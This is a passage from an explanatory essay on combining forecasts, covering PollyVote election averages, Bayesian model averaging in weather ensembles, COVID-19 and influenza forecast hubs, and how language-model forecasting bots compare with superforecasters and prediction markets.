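An average electoral vote total can also be an unlikely result. Polling errors in the swing states tend to go the same way, so one candidate is likely to win most of them, whereas the PollyVote's forecast of 276 to 262 suggests a split. The forecasting site Split Ticket (2024) gave Harris a 53% chance of winning but found that the most likely single outcome was a sweep of the swing states by one candidate. Trump won all seven.

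Probabilities summarize the Electoral College better than an average electoral vote total does. In 2024, the PollyVote's averaged forecasts gave Harris a 56% chance of winning the Electoral College and a 65% chance of winning the popular vote, and Graefe called both contests toss-ups. Extremizing these averages, or moving them further from 50%, would have been a mistake because most of the forecasters had looked at the same polls.

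Close races also make it misleading to judge polls by how often they name the winner. According to *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, that year's presidential polls picked the right winner only 63% of the time, their worst result since 1998. Yet AAPOR found that the state polls had their smallest errors in any presidential year since 1944. A poll that misses by 2 points can name the wrong winner in a one-point race, but not in a ten-point race.

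### Forecasters who use unequal weights

Ensemble Bayesian model averaging, which Jacob Montgomery, Florian Hollenbach and Michael Ward applied to elections in 2012, is the best-known alternative to equal weights. It treats each model's forecast as the centre of a bell curve and takes a weighted average of the curves, known as a linear pool. A model's weight is roughly the share of past elections that it predicted better than the other models did.

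Suppose that model A missed three past elections by 1, 1 and 4 points, model B missed them by 3, 3 and 0, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 2. The method starts with equal weights and calculates A's share of the credit for each result. That share is 73% for each of the first two elections and 12% for the third. The average, 53%, becomes A's new weight. Repeating the calculation with each new set of weights raises A's weight until it settles at 58%.

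As the previous section mentioned, this method's error was 34% lower than the typical model's but 18% higher than a simple average's. If the typical model misses by 3 points, this method would miss by about 2.0 and a simple average by about 1.7. Under Elliott and Liao's rule, estimating unrestricted weights for six forecasts from nine outcomes, as in that test, would raise the error variance by 5/9, or 56%. Restricting the weights to be positive limits this increase, but nine elections are still very few for estimating them.

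Poll aggregators combine polls. Some weight them by age, sample size or the pollster's record, while RealClearPolitics takes a plain average. Graefe and colleagues compared seven aggregators over the last 100 days before the 2016 election. The Princeton Election Consortium had the smallest error, 0.9 points, followed by RealClearPolitics with 1.4. The other five had errors of at least 1.5 points, including 1.7 for FiveThirtyEight's adjusted polls and 2.2 for HuffPost Pollster.

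The PollyVote averaged poll aggregators and did no better than the typical one. In October 2024 the eight aggregators it used put Harris between 51.1% and 51.7%, and all were about 2 points too high. Aggregators use largely the same polls, so averaging their results adds almost nothing.

**Bayesian models** combine polls with economic and political conditions. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) describe this approach in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*. It also needs a model of how opinion changes during a campaign. In its simplest form, it weights each source in inverse proportion to its variance. If the forecast from conditions is 49% of the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the forecast from polls is 52% with a standard deviation of 2, the polls get a weight of 9/13, or 0.69, and the combined forecast is 51.1%. This is Bates and Granger's formula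 for uncorrelated errors. As the election approaches, opinion has less time to change, so the polls' uncertainty falls and their weight rises.

The weights are wrong if the model ignores errors that the polls share. If twenty polls have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, their average has a variance of only 0.2, and the formula gives that average 98% of the weight. If the polls also share an error with a standard deviation of 2, the variance is 4.2 and the right weight is 68%.

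In 2016, FiveThirtyEight's model that included economic conditions missed by 0.9 points, while its polls-only version missed by 1.7. In October 2024, including them made almost no difference, with Harris at 51.5% in the model and 51.4% in the polling average. Gelman and colleagues add that elections are too rare to show whether such models state their uncertainty correctly, so forecasters' incentives could influence how much uncertainty they report.

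Betting markets erred differently in 2024. On October 8, the Iowa market forecast 53.4% of the vote for Harris, about 4 points too high, much as it had overestimated Clinton. The much larger Polymarket forecast 51.0% for Harris, and it was the only one of the PollyVote's expectation forecasts that put Trump ahead in the Electoral College, by 271 votes to 267. It deserves some credit for this, but it gave Trump only a 53% chance of winning.

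Betting prices also swung sharply near the end of the 2024 campaign. Fortune (2024) reported forecasts from a data scientist's site that converted betting odds into electoral votes. The site showed Trump with a large lead on October 26, Harris ahead with 301 votes on November 2, and Trump ahead by 12 votes on the evening of November 4. A forecast based on one day's prices therefore depended heavily on the day chosen, which is a good reason to average prices over several days, as the PollyVote does with the Iowa market.

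### Germany and France

The PollyVote has also forecast German federal elections since 2013. Forecasting several parties' vote shares gives more numbers to check, but the errors are not independent because the shares must sum to 100%. Over the last two months of the 2013 campaign, the combined forecast's error was 5% smaller than that of the polls and 41% smaller than that of the betting markets.

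*Combining Forecasts for the 2025 German Federal Election* (Graefe, 2025) gives the project's forecast as of January 30, just over three weeks before the vote. The table compares it with YouGov's final poll, published only days before the election.

| Party | PollyVote, January 30 (%) | YouGov's final poll (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 30.3 | 29 | 28.5 |
| AfD | 20.6 | 20 | 20.8 |
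| SPD | 17.3 | 16 | 16.4 |
| Greens | 12.6 | 13 | 11.6 |
| The Left | 3.9 | 8 | 8.8 |
| BSW | 5.1 | 5 | 4.98 |
| FDP | 4.1 | 4 | 4.3 |

The PollyVote's average error was 1.3 points, or 0.7 without the Left. Every forecast it included had put the Left below 5%, the share a party normally needs to enter parliament, so no weighting of them could have captured the party's late rise. The PollyVote's forecast for the BSW was only 0.1 points off, but it was on the wrong side of the 5% threshold. A very accurate forecast of vote shares can therefore be wrong about which parties enter parliament, just as it can be wrong about who wins the Electoral College.

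One German model used no opinion data and gave the CDU/CSU and the SPD 26% each. Graefe thought this might mean that the polls overestimated the CDU/CSU and underestimated the SPD. He was right about the CDU/CSU, but the model's forecast for the SPD was almost 10 points too high. Shared polling errors occur in Germany as well as in the United States. Graefe cites research by Peter Selb and colleagues that found industry-wide biases averaging between 0.9 and 3.2 points per party in German polls from 1994 to 2021.

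In France, the project has forecast only the 2022 presidential election.

### How much the record can show

The PollyVote has made forecasts ahead of six American presidential elections. It correctly predicted the winner of the popular vote in the first five, but in October 2024 it predicted that the loser would win. This record is a weak measure of its accuracy, because an error of the same size in the other direction would have given the right winner in 2024.

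Its lead over the best component is also fragile. From 2004 to 2020 its average error was 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 for the citizen forecasts. Adding the October 2024 errors of 1.6 and 0.3 points gives six-election averages of about 0.9 and 1.05, which removes most of the gap. Similar errors in the next election would put the citizen forecasts ahead. These averages are rough because they combine 100-day averages with errors from a single day.

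The same caution applies to the polls' Democratic lean. If polls were equally likely to miss in either direction, they would still miss on the same side in three straight presidential elections one time in four. Trump was on the ballot in all three and in neither midterm, so his supporters may be unusually hard to poll. Five elections are too few to separate that explanation from chance.

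## Weather, epidemics and AI forecasters

Weather, epidemic and AI forecasting offer much better evidence than the PollyVote on which weights work and how much error the component forecasts share, because their forecasts can be checked far more often. The PollyVote can be checked against one result every four years. Weather forecasts can be checked every day in hundreds of places, epidemic forecasts every week in every state, and the AI systems that now forecast world events answer hundreds of questions a season.

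### Averaging rain forecasts

Meteorologists were averaging probabilities before Bates and Granger wrote their paper. Sanders (1963) reported an experiment in which forecasters gave probabilities for various weather events. The averaged probabilities of two or more forecasters with comparable experience were more skilful than those of the most skilled individual.

The Brier score is a squared error, so the average of two different probabilities always scores better than the average of their separate scores. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 20% and another at 60%, averaging the two forecasts improves the score by 0.04, the square of half the gap between them, whether or not it rains.

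Staël von Holstein ran a similar but more extensive experiment in 1971. In 1977 Winkler, Murphy and Katz compared several ways of combining rain probabilities. Clemen reports that the simple average did well compared with averages weighted by past performance, and that adding forecasters generally improved accuracy. The forecast combination puzzle appeared in meteorology at about the same time as in economics.

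Weather forecasters also use computer models. A 1988 study by Murphy, Chen and Clemen found that human temperature forecasts added substantial information to the computer-based ones but did not use everything in them, so combining the two could improve on either.

### Many runs of one model, or many models

Weather forecasters use "ensemble" for two things. A single-model ensemble is many runs of one model from slightly different starting states, sometimes with small changes to its physics. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the starting state grow over the following days, so the spread of the runs gives some idea of how uncertain the forecast is. A multi-model ensemble combines models from different groups, which is closer to what Bates and Granger proposed.

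All the runs of one model share its faults. If a model makes valleys too warm on clear nights, all fifty of its runs will do so, and averaging them reduces only the error that comes from the starting state. A second model may have a different fault, so averaging the two models can also reduce the error that the first model's runs share.

Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, studied five runs of one model for the Pacific Northwest, each with a starting state from a different weather centre. If the outcome behaved like a sixth run, it would be equally likely to take any of the six ranks from lowest to highest. Four of these ranks lie between the lowest and highest run, so the range of the runs should contain the outcome 67% of the time. It contained only 29% of the temperatures and 54% of the air pressures. The runs differed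 too little because they left out most of the uncertainty about the model itself.

Bayesian model averaging, which Montgomery and colleagues later applied to elections, corrects this by adjusting each run for its past bias and then taking a weighted average of bell curves around the runs. As in any linear pool, disagreement adds to the variance of the combined forecast:

variance = spread between the runs + uncertainty around the best run.

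For example, two of five runs forecasting the temperature in Packwood, Washington State, on 14 June 2000 gave about 11°C and three gave about 18°C. With equal weights and no bias correction, the mean is 15.2°C and the spread between the runs contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 7² = 11.8 to the variance. If the curve around each run's forecast has a standard deviation of 2°C, the total variance is 15.8, which is a standard deviation of about 4°C. If all five runs had given 15°C, the spread would be zero, but the combined forecast would still have a standard deviation of 2°C. The actual temperature was outside the range of the five runs.

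Raftery and colleagues tested the method on two-day-ahead forecasts from January to June 2000. The combined temperature forecast had an error 8% lower than the plain average of the runs and 7% lower than the best run. Some of this gain may come from the bias correction rather than the weights. The 90% intervals were on average 66% shorter than intervals based on the historical record alone, and the forecasts were much better calibrated than the raw runs.

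Raftery and colleagues estimated one set of weights from all the stations together, using a moving window that was 25 days long in the Packwood example. By Elliott and Liao's rule, estimating unrestricted weights for five forecasts from 25 days at one station would raise the error variance by 4/25, or 16%. Combining the stations gives far more data, although errors at neighbouring stations are related.

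Another way to reduce the data needed is to give the same weight to all runs that differ only by random changes to the starting state. *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members* applies Bayesian model averaging to ensembles from several forecasting systems. The combination did better than any single system, even when one system was better than the others.

### Mixing physical and machine-learned weather models

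Physical weather models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere. Machine-learned models, which began to rival them in the early 2020s, learn from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They make different errors from the physical models and need much less computing power to run.

Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, tested combinations of three ensembles on temperatures at British weather stations from November 2024 to January 2025:

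- MOGREPS-UK, the British Met Office's detailed physical model of the United Kingdom, with 18 runs.
- IFS, the physical model of the European weather centre ECMWF, with 50 runs.
- AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's machine-learned model, also with 50 runs.

They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold. A lower score is better, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error. When a combination is a weighted average of distributions, its score follows an equation much like the one for the squared error of an average:

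score of the combination = weighted average of the models' scores − sum over all pairs of (wᵢ × wⱼ × Cᵢⱼ),

where Cᵢⱼ measures how far apart the distributions from models i and j are.

Suppose two models score 1.0°C and 1.2°C, and C is 0.5°C. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combination scores 1.04 − 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.96°C, which is better than either model. Equal weights give 0.975°C, and the best weights, 0.7 and 0.3, give 0.955°C. Giving the worse model a little weight improves the forecast whenever C is larger than the gap between the two scores, which is 0.2°C in this example.

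Sop Nkuiate and colleagues gave 80% of the weight to the better model at each forecast range and 20% to the other. MOGREPS-UK was better than the machine-learned model up to four days ahead and slightly worse on day five. The combination of the two beat both on all five days. The same was true for wind speed, and for temperature in July 2025. A combination of all three models, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, did best.

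Adding the machine-learned AIFS-CRPS to MOGREPS-UK helped about as much as adding the physical IFS. IFS and AIFS-CRPS gained least from being combined, despite being different kinds of model. AIFS-CRPS learned from a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF had made with IFS, so the two share some behaviour. Two days ahead, the diversity term reduced the score by about 9% for this pair, compared with 12% for MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS and 11% for MOGREPS-UK and IFS.

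Sop Nkuiate and colleagues conclude that diversity between models matters. Their figures suggest that accuracy mattered at least as much, since the IFS and AIFS-CRPS pair also lacked the most accurate model. The pair still beat both of its components between about 8 and 15 days ahead.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used scores from the test period to decide which model was better, so their weights benefited a little from hindsight. This could have mattered mainly around day five, when the models' ranking changed. They also found that correcting each model's errors before combining improved the result, and that correcting the combination as well improved it further, especially for the first few days. This fits Ranjan and Gneiting's proof that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated.

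Fixed weights can't adapt to the day's weather. *TaiJi* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a small neural network to choose the weights separately for every point on the globe and every forecast range up to ten days. The network's inputs are the state of the atmosphere when the forecast starts and the forecasts themselves, which come from three machine-learned models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi) and two versions of IFS. The network also adds a correction that doesn't depend on the weights. Training took about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards.

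On forecasts for 2020, TaiJi beat the best of its five components for nearly every combination of eight weather variables and 20 forecast ranges. It favoured GraphCast for the first days and, further ahead, the average of the IFS runs at high latitudes and FuXi in the tropics. The test scored all forecasts against ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which makes IFS's short-range errors look larger than they are.

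Tropical cyclone forecasters often use the equal-weight average of several models' tracks, called the consensus. A separate version of TaiJi for these storms had a track error about 10% smaller than the consensus at 36 hours, and its error stayed smaller up to four days ahead. All the component models moved the storms too slowly, and weights that add up to one cannot remove a bias that every model shares. TaiJi halved this bias up to 60 hours ahead.

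Equal weights are easier to beat in weather forecasting than in economics because the physics changes little from year to year and the number of past forecasts is enormous, which makes estimated weights much more reliable. Meteorologists are also trying to combine models without averaging their output. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) describes a method that pushes each run of a physical model towards a machine-learned forecast during the run. The method adjusts only the large-scale weather patterns, and the physical model works out the local detail.

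### Epidemic forecast hubs

Epidemic forecasters have much shorter records to work from than meteorologists, and people change their behaviour in response to the disease. A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format and publishes a combination. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began running influenza forecasting challenges in the 2013/14 season, and researchers set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020.

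The COVID-19 hub asked each team for weekly forecasts up to four weeks ahead. For deaths, each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, from the 1% to the 99% quantile. The hub's ensemble combined the teams' forecasts one quantile at a time, using the mean at first and switching to the median in the summer of 2020.

Suppose five teams put the 90% quantile for a state's hospital admissions next week at 130, 150, 155, 160 and 900, the last because of a data error. The mean is 299 and the median is 155. The hub scores a 90% quantile with a penalty of 0.9 for each admission above it or 0.1 for each admission short of it. The median's penalty is therefore 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if 200 people are admitted and 0.1 × 55 = 5.5 if 100 are. Averaged over many quantiles, these penalties closely approximate the CRPS.

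Estee Cramer, Nicholas Reich and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, compared an ensemble's forecasts from April 2020 to October 2021 with those of 27 individual models. The ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths, while the accuracy of individual models varied greatly between places and periods. Only two thirds of the models beat a naive baseline.

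A European hub combined COVID-19 forecasts for 32 countries. Katharine Sherratt and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, found that the hub's ensemble did better than 83% of the individual models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. They also found that using the median instead of the mean mattered more than the choice of model weights.

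For the 2017/18 influenza season, Reich and other researchers from four teams combined 21 models using the weights that had worked best over past seasons. On average, the combination did better than each of the 21 models and the CDC's simple average of every model in its challenge. But in a 2023 study of the American COVID-19 hub, Evan Ray and colleagues found that an unweighted median was a good choice, because the teams' relative accuracy kept changing and some forecasts occasionally didn't match the reported data. Weights based on past accuracy could also help where some teams had consistently done well.

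The difference makes sense. Influenza returns every winter, so forecasters can use several past seasons to see which models work. COVID-19 had no past seasons in 2020, and a model that did well in the spring could be wrong in the summer when a new variant or a lockdown changed the course of the epidemic.

The ensembles did worst when the epidemic changed direction or speed. In a 2024 paper, Velma Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases by 24 teams and found that ensembles did better than other approaches overall. But as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, when hospitals most needed a warning, intervals that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half.

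A median can make this problem worse. Suppose that 12 of 20 teams expect admissions to keep rising, to between 120 and 131, and the other eight expect them to fall to about 92. The median is then about 121 or 122, near the bottom of the larger group's range, while the mean is about 112. The median protects better against one absurd forecast, but it also gives little weight to a minority that has correctly foreseen a peak. Most teams fit their models to the same reported cases, so they often miss a turn together, and neither the median nor the mean can correct this.

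The influenza hub has since moved to forecasting hospital admissions, also in quantiles. Sarabeth Mathis and colleagues (2024) evaluated the 2021/22 and 2022/23 seasons. The ensemble ranked second in accuracy in 2021/22, when 6 of 23 models beat the naive baseline, and fifth in 2022/23, when 12 of 18 did. As with the PollyVote, some models beat the combination, but nobody could reliably identify them beforehand. Here too, the forecasts were least accurate during rapid changes.

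### Crowds of language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give probabilities for events such as elections or company announcements. A forecaster can ask one model the same question many times, since its answers vary at random, or ask several different models. The forecaster then usually takes the median or mean of the answers, and sometimes corrects the result for the models' typical biases.

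Averaging a model's answers to the same question reduces only the random part of its error. If 80% of the error variance comes from error shared by every answer, and a single answer has an error variance of 1, the formula from the first section gives a variance of 0.84 for the average of five answers and 0.802 for the average of a hundred. Adding another model's answers can reduce the remaining 0.8 if that model makes different mistakes.

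The best-known early test of combining AI forecasts is *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues. They combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with the combined forecasts of 925 people in a three-month tournament. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but a test with 31 questions could detect only a large difference. The models' average forecast was also well above 50%, though only about half the events happened. Adding more models of the same kind would not remove this shared bias.

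Schoenegger and colleagues also showed two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the median human forecast. The models' forecasts improved by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate. Like Weinberg's theatre managers, the models used the other forecast less effectively than a fixed rule did.

There is little direct evidence on how closely different models' forecasting errors correlate. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models on other tasks, including multiple-choice tests. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, unrelated mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.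 If the same is true of forecasting, the gain from combining the leading models will shrink as they improve.

Choosing models that differ from one another may therefore matter more than adding models. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) compared 25 language models on 350 questions unrelated to forecasting, and used their behaviour on these questions to pick a small group of dissimilar models. On two sets of forecasting questions, a group of three did better than a majority vote of all 25, at about a fifth of the cost. Groups picked this way also did better than random groups of the same size. However, a majority vote is a weak benchmark because it ignores how confident each model is and counts near-duplicates separately.

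Tests on past events also need caution, because the outcome may be in a model's training data or the model may find it through a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims, based on such tests, that AI matches top human forecasters. The strongest evidence comes from tournaments on events whose outcomes are not yet known.

### AI, expert forecasters and markets

The forecasting website Metaculus runs such a tournament for bots, programs that use language models to research and answer questions automatically. It combines the forecasts of ten leading bots and compares this team with a team of ten professional forecasters. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

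| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap between the professional and bot teams has almost disappeared since 2025. In the summer of 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. But the two teams were almost level, so combining forecasts may have helped the bots more than it helped the professionals.

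The number of bots in the team mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, and teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. Equal weights work well when the forecasters are about equally good, as in the American economic survey, but anyone can enter a bot, so the bots may differ widely in skill. Past accuracy is therefore worth using here, at least to decide which forecasts to include, as in the select crowds that Mannes and colleagues studied.

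*FutureEval Spring Results* covers a season with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. On 99 of those questions, it compares professional forecasters with a team of the ten bots that finished highest. Choosing the team from the final ranking gives the bots some benefit of hindsight. A forecaster who had to choose ten bots in January would probably have done slightly worse.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. A reader commenting on the results pointed out that this compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

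The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters' median. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another language model then reads the models' reasoning and produces the final probability. This step replaces a fixed rule for combining forecasts with judgment. People who combine forecasts by judgment have often done worse than a simple average. The published results don't separate the effect of the final model's judgment from that of the searches.

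The superforecasters last gave forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to treating the comparison as a live contest. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

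Results from open tournaments agree with the benchmark. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that in late August AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, including first. He works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

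Prediction markets remain harder to beat. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from markets, and forecasters receive the current price with each one. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had evaluated by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating the price. None reliably beat it after allowing for the number of statistical tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

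A forecast that is no more accurate than market prices can still improve accuracy when combined with them. Granger and Newbold treated this as the question of whether one forecast encompasses another. Alur and colleagues found in 2025 that their AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the prices on a set of actively traded markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. The system gathers several forecasts for each event from language models that search the news, and a supervising model reconciles them. Its forecasts evidently contained information that traders had missed. The gain may shrink as traders use the same AI systems, because the prices and the AI forecasts will then share more of their errors.
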